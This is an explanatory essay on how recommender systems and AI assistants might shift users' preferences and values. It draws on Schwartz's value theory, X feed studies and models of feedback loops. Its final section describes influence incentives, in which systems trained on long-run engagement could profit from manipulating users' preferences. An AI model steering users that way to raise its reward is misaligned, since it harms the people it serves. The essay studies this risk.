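# How recommendation and decision systems can change the values of the people who use them

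## Values, preferences and the systems that learn from them

Recommender systems are programs that select and order items for a user based on predictions of behaviour. They choose what appears on the front page of a video site, in the feed of a social network and among the suggestions in a shopping app. AI assistants answer questions and give advice in conversation, and some systems make choices on a person's behalf. All of these systems use records of what people do and influence what they do next. Over months or years, that influence may change people's tastes, habits and opinions of particular things, and possibly what they consider important in life.

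Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, observe that most work on aligning AI with human preferences treats those preferences as fixed targets for a system to infer and satisfy. They cite a long line of research in psychology and economics against that assumption, and describe preferences as layers of short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and abstract values. Every layer can change, though probably some more easily than others, and a finding about one layer is weak evidence about the others.

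### One viewer, four possible changes

Suppose a woman uses a video app mainly for recipes. Some of the recipes are for high-protein meals, and the app starts showing her workout videos, which she also watches. Six months later, much of her feed comes from trainers who present a strict daily routine as the mark of a serious person and comfort as a weakness. She now holds a strict view of self-discipline herself. She could have changed in several quite different ways to arrive at this view.

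A preference is a liking for one option over another, and it may be momentary or lasting. Her preferences have changed if she now picks the workout where she would once have picked the recipe. Choosing can itself cause such a change. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people rated an option more highly after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If she had no firm opinion of fitness videos, watching a few could help create a taste for them.

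A habit is a behaviour that a person repeats in a familiar setting with little deliberation, such as opening an app on waking or exercising at six. Habits can form without any change of opinion, and they can continue after the person no longer feels the liking that started them.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular object, policy or person. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) gives examples ranging from a mosquito to capitalism. The viewer's attitudes would change if she came to admire a certain trainer, or to disapprove of colleagues who skip the gym.

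A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important across situations and ranks against other such goals. Much more has to change for a person's values to shift than for her preferences to shift. If she came to value self-discipline more, it would have to weigh more when she considers a job offer, brings up a child or plans a free Sunday, and something else, perhaps pleasure or independence, would have to weigh less. Value drift is a lasting change in the order of importance of a person's values that builds up over time.

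Her new opinions are a poor guide to whether that has happened. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists self-discipline under conformity, the value of restraining impulses that would upset others or break social rules, but a person may admire a hard regime because of a different value, such as wanting to succeed or wanting others to look up to her. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, calls it hazardous to infer basic priorities from particular attitudes, since any one attitude may reflect several values. One of his examples is a short survey that sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by their goals for their country. When researchers replaced the item on fighting rising prices with one on creating jobs, the size of each group changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices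 item produced more when inflation was high.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and conclude that someone's values have changed when only the ways she acts on them have. Hanel and colleagues report that people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom associate the same value with different examples. When asked when equality matters, some people thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay, and others of abolishing racism. Similarly, the viewer may have always valued achievement, and pursued it first by making difficult soufflés and now by lifting heavier weights. Her days would look very different, but the order of her values would be the same.

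### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory is the most widely used account of how values relate to one another. He derives values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Because everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in all cultures to recognise much the same values, though they may rank them differently.

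*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) places ten basic values around a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so a single action can serve both. Seeking promotion, for instance, may serve achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict, so pursuing one tends to obstruct the other. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. The ten values form four higher-order groups, in two opposed pairs.

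| Higher-order group | Basic values and their goals | Opposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and acting for oneself); stimulation (novelty and challenge); hedonism (pleasure) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint, keeping to norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status, control of people and resources) | Self-transcendence |
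| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

"Conservation" here means keeping things as they are, not protecting the environment, which belongs to universalism. Hedonism lies on the border with self-enhancement and shares something with it. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, so the borders are a matter of convenience, and a later version of the theory divides the circle into nineteen narrower values.

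Hanel and colleagues report that researchers have reproduced this structure in more than 80 countries. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed one type of value, and its neighbours moved in the same direction, its opposites moved in the other, and values a quarter-turn away did not change. So if conformity has really become more important to the viewer, tradition and security should tend to become more important too, and stimulation and self-direction less important.

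Schwartz (2022) notes that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Someone who keeps a strict routine on weekdays and has a long lunch on Sunday may be acting on a settled order of priorities.

### Measuring what matters more

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures this order without asking people about their values directly. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" represents hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" represents conformity. The method assumes that people can recognise their own values in someone else even if they have never put them into words.

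Raw answers are hard to compare because some people give high marks to nearly everything. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores. They subtract a respondent's average over all items from her score on each value, as GESIS, a German social science institute, explains. For example, one respondent scores 5 on hedonism and 4 on conformity, with an overall average of 4.5, and another scores 3.5 and 2.5, with an average of 3. Both end up with +0.5 for hedonism and −0.5 for conformity, which shows that they rank the two values in the same order and by the same margin, even though the first respondent gives higher marks.

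Schwartz makes this correction because he holds that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure relative importance. Centred scores sum to zero over the whole questionnaire, so in any study of drift, one value can rise only if others fall. Some of the apparent opposition between values is therefore arithmetic, although the arithmetic does not determine which values fall. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) obtained relative scores more directly by asking people to pick the most and least important values in successive sets of five.

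A person's score can change between two surveys because of noise alone, especially with the short, 21-item version. Schwartz reports an average reliability of .57 for that version and .77 for the ten values in the 57-item version. Reliability here measures how well the items for one value agree with each other, and 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Two meanings of "stable"

Reports that values are stable may refer to either of two measures. Rank-order stability is the extent to which people's scores keep the same order relative to one another over time, given as a correlation. Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score. One measure can show complete stability while the other shows change, as in this invented example of four people's centred scores for conformity.

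| | First survey | Later survey if everyone rises | Later survey if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Person B | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Person C | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Person D | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Group average | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Correlation with first survey | – | +1 | −1 |

If all four people's scores rise by half a point, rank-order stability is perfect even though everyone has changed. Everyone also changes if the order reverses, but the average stays the same. Both cases matter for systems with very many users, because an app that gently pushed everyone in one direction would not change the correlation, and one that pushed different people in opposite directions could leave the average unchanged.

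Value drift concerns the order of values within one person, which neither measure captures. To measure how stable that order is, researchers correlate a person's whole list of priorities at one time with their list at a later time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) applied all three approaches to 1,599 Dutch people over twelve years. The rank-order correlations averaged .53 between successive surveys, one to three years apart, and .44 across the full twelve years. The small gap between those figures suggests that the short-interval correlation is far below 1 more because of measurement error than real change. How stability varies with age is a separate question, and it is important for children and adolescents.

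### How a recommender works

The viewer's app has far more videos than it could score in detail for her. The starting pool can run to billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual solution as a pipeline. Automated moderation first removes prohibited material, and then a fast, fairly crude program picks out hundreds of candidate items that might interest her.

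A more powerful model then predicts her engagement with each candidate. Engagement means measured behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time, which platforms use as a stand-in for what users want. The system combines the predictions into one score, in the simplest form a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(finishes the video) + w₂ × P(likes it) + w₃ × P(shares it) + …

Here P is a predicted probability, and the platform sets the weights. Suppose the formula counts only finishing, with a weight of 1, and liking, with a weight of 2. A recipe that she would finish with probability 0.30 and like with probability 0.05 scores 0.40. A workout with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.04 scores 0.48, so it ranks higher in her feed even though she is less likely to press "like". Engineers sometimes call this formula a "value model", but it is unrelated to values in Schwartz's sense. Real formulas also include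 terms for things like low-quality news, and a final stage reorders the list, for example to avoid a run of near-identical clips.

A recommendation system logs how a user responds to its recommendations, and the log becomes training data. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe this process at LinkedIn, a network of 1.2 billion members, in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. Their model takes in up to a thousand of the posts most recently shown to a member, and the member's response to each, to predict how the member will respond to each new candidate post. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily with new interactions. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations affect the behaviour used to train the next recommendations.

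The staged design has been standard for about a decade but is now being replaced in some systems. *TGR* (2026), from Tencent, describes models that generate the whole ordered list at once instead of retrieving and ranking items separately. These models also learn from users' behaviour, so the loop remains.

The log omits things that matter as much for the viewer as what it records. A finished workout video produces the same record whether she enjoyed it, watched from habit, admired the trainer or has reordered her priorities in life. In *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute raises the concern that maximising predicted engagement can favour clicks and likes over stronger signs of long-term value to the user. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people state which of Schwartz's values they wanted more or less of,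 and re-ranked their Twitter/X feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to the platform's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean identical orders. So engagement ranking does not simply reproduce the values people ask for, but this result does not show whether feeds change people's values.

### Assistants and systems that decide

A recommender arranges things that other people have made and leaves the user to choose among them. An AI assistant composes an answer for one person and one question. If the viewer asks whether to take a better-paid job with longer hours, the assistant may recommend an answer. Even if it doesn't, it can affect her decision through what it includes and leaves out, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) points out. It may, for example, say a lot about the salary and little about the evenings at home. The video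 app has only her viewing record to work with, whereas she may explain her reasons to the assistant in her own words.

Other systems choose for her. A program might draw up her training plan, order her groceries and book her classes. She no longer compares the options, and the data show only whether she objected. A feed influences her mainly through what she sees, but a system that chooses for her can also change which decisions she gets practice in making.

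### Three tests for value drift

Suppose a good questionnaire shows the viewer's priorities moving towards conformity over the half-year. Attributing value drift to the app would still require three kinds of evidence.

The comparison test is to ask how a person would have changed without the system. People take up exercise after an illness, a new job or a new friendship, and such events can change their values too. An induced preference shift is only the part of a change that the system's choices caused. Nobody can observe how one person would have changed otherwise, so researchers randomly assign people to different conditions and compare the groups. The comparison they choose limits what they can conclude. Rahman and colleagues had some of their 200 participants discuss a dilemma with an AI assistant and others read a fixed text, which was also AI-generated. This design isolates the effect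 of conversing, but it cannot show how either group differs from people who used no AI.

To count as drift, a change must also last. The values a person has most in mind during one decision shift easily with context, whereas the underlying order of their values usually changes over years. In the same experiment, the assistants shifted people's reported priorities away from social goals and towards personal ones, but the difference from the control group had almost disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI. Testing whether the viewer's change lasts would require measuring her values again well after she stopped using the app. While she still opens it every morning, a lasting change looks the same as a temporary one that each day's videos renew. The length of the wait is a matter of judgement, but a few minutes or hours are not enough to establish drift.

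The last test is the breadth of the change. Schwartz distinguishes a person's general priorities from her priorities in a particular setting, such as work or family, which vary around the general ones. If the viewer has become stricter only about food and exercise, her attitudes have changed, perhaps strongly, but her values may not have. Value drift should also affect how she judges a lazy colleague's good idea, a friend's impulsive trip or her own free time. On the full questionnaire, her scores for the values next to conformity should rise with it, and her scores for those on the opposite side of the circle should fall.

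## How the loop between user and recommender moves preferences

The feedback loop between a recommender and its user can move the user's preferences as it repeats. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the loop as running from behaviour to data, to the algorithm, to exposure, and back to behaviour.

The viewer whose app ranked a workout video above a recipe, by 0.48 to 0.40, sees the workout at the top of her feed and watches it to the end while waiting for a pan to heat. The app logs that it showed her the video and that she finished it but did not press "like". The next update raises the predicted probability that she will finish a workout video from 0.40 to, say, 0.45. The probability of a like remains 0.04 and a like still counts double, so a similar workout now scores 0.53. More workouts outrank the best recipe, and recipes move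 down the feed or drop out of it. She cannot respond to recipes she does not see, so the app collects less evidence about her interest in cooking.

So far the viewer may not have changed. Her preferences change only if watching workouts makes her like them more. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates the two processes, using "filter bubble" for the limited selection that a system shows and "echo chamber" for the strengthening or weakening of a person's interest through repeated exposure.

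This can happen without anyone intending it. The app in the example only predicts her response to the next item. In *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2021) warn that even systems this short-sighted can cause systematic and undesirable shifts in preferences, although planning over a long horizon adds an incentive to cause them. Lerman traces the problem to a mismatch between the behaviour these systems predict well and what people want, need or value.

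### Replies and values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured this mismatch on X, formerly Twitter. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values and installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they followed, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A language model fine-tuned on human judgements labelled the posts with the nineteen values of Schwartz's refined theory. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

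Participants tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between participants' own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed was a modest 0.302. For the values that the algorithm amplified, it was also modest, but negative, at −0.150. The algorithm gave the most promotion to posts expressing conservation values, and demoted those expressing self-transcendence, such as caring for others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had found X's ranking almost unrelated to the one people asked for, whereas here it slightly favored values that participants held less strongly.

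To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants liked, reposted and replied to in the following 24 hours.

| Average rank correlation with participants' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

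Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, perhaps because people often reply in order to object. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argued with posts they disliked could therefore have been shown more of them and argued again.

Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism that still needs a causal test. The evidence on replies is also thin, because the researchers had labels for 961 engagement events from 149 people and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The mismatch itself is better supported. In a preregistered replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats but slightly positive, at 0.037, for Republicans.

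The study measured exposure and did not test whether anyone's values changed. A feed that conflicts with a person's values might draw her towards other values, make her hold her own more firmly, or do neither. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports on a separate randomised experiment on X that did find shifts in political attitudes.

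X has also rebuilt its ranking system since 2024. It now ranks posts with a model based on Grok, its AI system, but the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements (X, 2026). In August 2026 the company published the weights it was using, and copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). By December a reply between people who follow each other was worth 20 points and a like 0.708, according to the reading of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release. The same release has labels that cancel the reply points of posts that fish for replies, though Mick could not confirm that this feature was switched on. Replies can still count heavily, but the 2024 results may not describe today's feed.

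### Engagement as a stand-in for what people want

The mismatch also appears when researchers ask people about particular posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a reverse-chronological one. Users only slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-based timeline made people spend more time on the platform.

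One possible reply is that people's clicks show what they want more accurately than their answers to questions do, and that people enjoy things they don't like to admit to. A 2023 experiment, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, partly supports this. People who received recommendations matched to what they actually wanted were more likely to choose the recommended items, and enjoyed them more, than people who received recommendations matched to what they ideally wanted. But they also felt their time was less well spent, were willing to pay less for the service and were less inclined to use it again. Their clicks reflected a real preference, but it conflicted with a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on.

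Engagement is an even weaker guide when preferences can change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. It did worse than a standard recommender for users with fixed tastes. For users whose tastes follow what they see, it produced higher engagement and a more diverse mix of items, because it kept pushing them on to something new. A company tracking engagement and diversity would see this as an improvement.

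### How exposure could change a liking

Simulations like this need a rule for how a person responds to what she sees. Curmei and colleagues base theirs on three effects from experimental psychology.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, and each further exposure raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. The formal rule moves the person's preference a fixed fraction, γ, of the way towards whatever she sees:

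new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

Suppose the viewer's liking for workouts is 0.2, a workout video counts as 1, and γ is 0.1. One video raises her liking to 0.28 and a second to about 0.35. Each step is smaller than the one before, and her liking approaches 1 without passing it. The size of each step does not depend on whether she enjoyed the video.

In operant conditioning, people and animals repeat behaviour that brings reward and drop behaviour that brings discomfort. The formal version changes a user's preferences according to surprise, the gap between her present experience and a weighted average of earlier ones. She moves towards a kind of video when one is better than she expected, and away from it when one is worse. In simulations with a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating, the user's preferences moved in cycles. Her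 enthusiasm grew until her expectations caught up, then a slightly disappointing item started a decline that left her with almost no interest until something else pleased her. Curmei and colleagues say they know of no psychological finding of such cycles, so the cycles may be a fault in their formula.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of feelings to a baseline. In one study, people's happiness with a song fell 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. In another, students' happiness with a sticker fell 4.5 points over three days. The rule for hedonic adaptation moves a person's preference a fixed fraction of the way back to baseline at every step, whatever the system shows.

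Mere exposure and adaptation together predict that most of the liking a recommender builds will fade soon after the exposure stops. If the viewer's baseline liking for workouts is 0.2 and both effects have a strength of 0.1, showing her workouts at every step brings her liking to 0.6, where the two effects cancel. If she then deletes the app, only adaptation acts, and after ten steps her liking has fallen to about 0.34. A survey during her months of use would show that her liking had tripled, but not that most of the gain depended on her continuing to use the app.

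The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal. The experiments behind these rules lasted from seconds to days, and Curmei and colleagues did not fit their models to data from a working recommender. They say the models need such a test before anyone relies on them.

### A worked example

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) uses a different rule. People's preferences move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike, and they move further when the feeling is stronger. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

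The model represents preferences as a vector, a list with one number for each attribute of the items. In this example, the first number stands for workouts and the second for cooking. The viewer starts at (0.8, 0.6), so she likes both but leans towards workouts. The app shows her a pure workout video, (1, 0). Her liking for it is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

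The update adds a small multiple of the item to her preferences, in proportion to how much she likes it. With a step size of 0.1, it adds 0.1 × 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.08, 0), which gives (0.88, 0.6). The model then rescales this vector to length one by dividing it by its current length, √(0.88² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.065, which gives (0.83, 0.56). The table shows how her preferences change as the app keeps showing her the same kind of video.

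| Workout videos shown | Workouts | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Before rescaling, each step multiplies the workout number by 1.1 and leaves the cooking number unchanged, so the ratio of cooking to workouts, which starts at 0.75, is divided by 1.1 each time. Her interest in cooking falls because the model keeps the vector at length one, not because anything she watched gave her a reason to like cooking less. The model treats interest as a fixed amount to be divided among topics. That may be reasonable for viewing time, which is limited, but a real person could take up exercise and still love cooking as much as before.

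The direction of the change depends on where she starts. If her first number had been slightly negative, the same videos would have moved it towards −1, and if it had been exactly zero, they would have had no effect. Under this rule, the mismatched posts on X would push people further from the values those posts express, whereas under mere exposure they would draw people closer.

Dean and Morgenstern also consider a step size that shrinks over time, to model people who become harder to influence as they see more items. Recommending the same item repeatedly still brings their preferences all the way to it, but more slowly.

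In this model, the app can please a viewer with almost any item she likes a little at the start, because repetition turns it into a favourite. High ratings after six months would then be poor evidence that the app had found what suited her.

How preferences change across a population depends on how the system selects items. In earlier work with the same rule, showing everyone the same content split them into two opposed camps. When each person is instead shown the available item closest to their preferences, people's preferences move toward the available items, and small differences between people with similar preferences disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". For example, two viewers with slightly different mixtures of interests would both come to like only workouts if workouts were the closest match in the catalogue for each of them.

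A recommender can also keep preferences roughly constant. Suppose the app picks at random, with equal probability, between the workout video at (1, 0) and a mostly cooking video at (0.28, 0.96). These lie at equal angles on either side of the viewer's starting point, so their pulls balance, and her preferences stay close to (0.8, 0.6) if the step size shrinks suitably. Always showing her the best match would move her preferences toward that video unless the match were perfect. To use this method, the app needs suitable items on both sides of her starting point and has to know where that point is.

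### Runaway and settled interests

Jiang and colleagues ask in more general terms when repeated exposure sends an interest to an extreme. In their simplest case, each showing of an item changes a person's interest in it like this:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

Here b adds the same amount at each showing, and k sets how the change depends on her current interest. If k is above zero, a stronger interest grows faster. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 0.5 reaches about 3.4 after 20 showings and 59 after 50. If k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, it approaches 1 from any starting point.

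Curmei and colleagues' model of mere exposure is an instance of the settling case, with k equal to −γ. Two models in which people come to like what they see can therefore predict completely different long-run preferences, depending on whether liking something more strengthens or weakens the effect of the next exposure.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a result for interests that change partly at random. An interest will at some point pass any limit, however large, if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. They call these conditions mild, and even an interest that wanders at random, with no reinforcement, can meet them. They add a stronger condition for an interest to go to an extreme and stay there, which is that it must be pushed steadily, on average, upwards when it is high and downwards when it is low.

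In their simulation, a user had 100 items to choose from and saw five at a time, for 5,000 rounds. A click changed her interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the other direction. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed their selections to the five items that reinforced her interest most. The fifth picked items at random, and her interests still drifted, but much more slowly. In this model, whether an interest becomes extreme depends on the person's own responses, and the recommender affects how fast that happens.

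A recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little random noise to this recommender sped up the shift further, because random picks uncovered items with a stronger pull. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

In this model, interests stopped running away when new items arrived fast enough that no single item appeared too often. But an "item" can also be a whole category, such as workout videos. A video app that constantly adds new clips may therefore still show one category often enough for a user's interest in it to run away.

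In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that the earlier model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a response to one item to predict responses to similar ones. Their own model represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and predicts the probability that a user will like an item from how well their lists match. They assume that the user's true probability is always a little further from one half than the prediction, so it is slightly higher when the prediction is above one half and slightly lower when the prediction is below.

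Suppose the system predicts that a user will like a workout with probability 0.62. With the medium sensitivity that Kalimeris and colleagues use in many of their simulations, the true probability is 0.79. If the system corrects its estimate to 0.79, the true probability moves to 0.85, and each further correction moves it again. The gap between estimate and truth shrinks as her opinion becomes firmer, but it never closes. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently varied set of items, the only resting point is a user with no preferences, and that preferences starting anywhere else move away from it. In their simulations, probabilities of liking drifted towards 1 or 0. Even when only 0.1% of items belonged to a problematic category, the chance that the system would recommend one to an interested user kept rising.

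Curmei and colleagues criticise both models. They argue that Jiang and colleagues' model is implausible because it predicts an unlimited interest in one kind of content, which nobody develops. This only partly answers Jiang and colleagues, who show that their results also hold for interests confined to a limited range, where "running away" means moving towards the end of the range. The objection to Kalimeris and colleagues' model is harder to answer. In that model, the user's true preference depends directly on the system's estimate of it, so the preference changes whenever the estimate does. A real viewer has no access to the app's estimate, which can influence her only through the videos she sees.

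Facebook ran a live test as part of this work. It chose users for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up more than a quarter of what they saw over a week, and for one group it cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. The test lasted three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group. The treated group saw fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Apparently the feed had been showing them more of these videos than was good even for engagement. But Facebook did not measure people's preferences before and after, so the test supports the remedy but provides little evidence about whether preferences drifted.

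### Users who choose, tire and leave

All these models treat the person as rather passive. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, examine what difference that makes. They start from the puzzle that automated accounts blindly following YouTube's recommendations end up with more and more extreme videos, while real people's browsing records suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such videos.

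One simulation had 600 users, 600 items and five political topics, from far left to far right. When users picked at random from what the system offered, extreme topics became more common. For a user who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over twenty steps. When users picked according to their own tastes, they consumed extreme topics no more than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Most users had little interest in extreme items and passed them over, so the system offered fewer.

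Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their result something like an existence proof, because it shows that a simple model can explain the puzzle but doesn't show that YouTube works this way. The model gives good reason to doubt that recommendations push people against their inclinations. But its simulated users have fixed tastes, so it can't be used to test whether the inclinations themselves change. The amplification models describe someone with a mild interest who chooses the recommended workout because she likes it.

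People may also resist on purpose. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users who follow different rules for when to click. In one case, a user with an original opinion of −1 repeatedly receives the same recommendation, at +1. Under an adaptive rule, her opinion swings back and forth but ends each block of steps within 0.1 of where she began. She also gets more out of the platform than under the other two rules.

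Users can only partly resist a recommender when they influence each other. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates 10,000 users whose opinions also depend on those of the people around them. Careful clicking protects them from most of the direct effect of recommendations, but their opinions still change as their neighbours' opinions change. The viewer could ignore every fitness video and still pick up a stricter view of self-discipline from friends who watch them. Outside a simulation, those friends may just as well influence her in the other direction, and so may a doctor, an injury or a new job.

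Boredom and departure also counteract runaway interests. Research that Dean and Morgenstern cite found that people quickly tire of recommendations that are too similar, so repetition weakens their effect, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's own model it strengthens it. The people who received what they wanted, rather than what they ideally wanted, were less inclined to come back. People who leave drop out of both the loop and the data, so a platform that studies only its active users will tend to see those whom the feed suits or has changed.

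### Drift that nobody has measured

The models disagree because each assumes a different account of how people change. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the Facebook work, calls users' slight tendency to reinforce their opinions "our main assumption". Amplification provably follows from that assumption, but the proof cannot show that real people have the tendency or how strong it is. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) likewise argues that the choice of behavioural model critically shapes the outcome of recommender simulations in general.

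The preferences in these models are also narrow. They cover genres, topics and other attributes of items, or in some cases opinions on a single issue. A viewer at (0.99, 0.11) likes workout videos very much, but the model does not represent whether she ranks achievement above pleasure when she considers a job offer. Even a well-tested version would therefore describe changes in users' tastes without showing whether their values had changed.

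The assumption is hard to test because, as Jiang and colleagues note, a person's interests are hidden and researchers need a substitute for them. The obvious substitute is the log of clicks and viewing times, but two different histories can produce the same log. The viewer may always have liked workouts, which the app gradually detected, or she may have had no strong feelings about them until the app's choices gave her the taste. In both cases the feed narrows and the completion rate climbs. To tell them apart, researchers need a randomised comparison and a measure of what people like that does not come from the feed.

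## Why optimising for long-run engagement can reward changing the user

In most of the models so far, the recommender picks whatever suits the user best at the next step, and any change in her preferences is a side effect. If a system's reward also counts her later engagement, changing her preferences can raise the reward. A system has an influence incentive when its training objective gives it higher reward for changing the user.

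### Russell's argument

The best-known version of this concern comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell considers algorithms that maximise the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He argues that the real way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find items she likes, because a system can supply a predictable user with items she is likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and calls Russell's claim bold and surprising.

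The argument applies to a system only if its reward includes the user's later clicks. Russell's passage mentions only click-through, but a system judged solely on the next click gets no reward for changing what the user will like next month. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) identifies the danger in recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over many steps.

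The system's choices must also affect what the user later likes. Laboratory experiments on mere exposure give this some support, at least for small effects over short periods.

Optimising for long-run engagement can reward changing a user only if some preferences bring in more clicks than others. The reward rises only if she comes to like something in the catalogue more strongly than she liked anything before. Making her more predictable is not enough, because a user who reliably ignores everything is predictable but never clicks.

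Finally, the engagement gained after the change has to exceed the engagement lost while producing it. Suppose the woman with the video app finishes 30% of the recipe videos she sees, but would finish 60% of training videos if she became devoted to a strict training routine. To change her, the system has to show her ten clips about discipline, and she would finish only 10% of them. Over the next 100 videos, recipes alone would bring an average of 30 completed views, while the ten clips followed by 90 training videos would bring 1 + 54 = 55. Changing her brings more completed views if the system counts at least 17 videos ahead. A system that counts only the next video would never start showing the clips.

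If all of this holds, a policy that changes her produces more long-run engagement than one that leaves her alone. A policy is a system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The argument does not show whether a real system would learn such a policy.

### Rewards that depend on the person

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step a system observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. A single fixed function gives the reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

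M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ (theta) is the set of "cognitive states" that the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything in her that affects how she evaluates what the system does.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
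- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state θ gives to that step.

Unlike in the ordinary model, the same step can receive different rewards depending on who judges it. The system's action can also change the judge, because θ′ depends on a.

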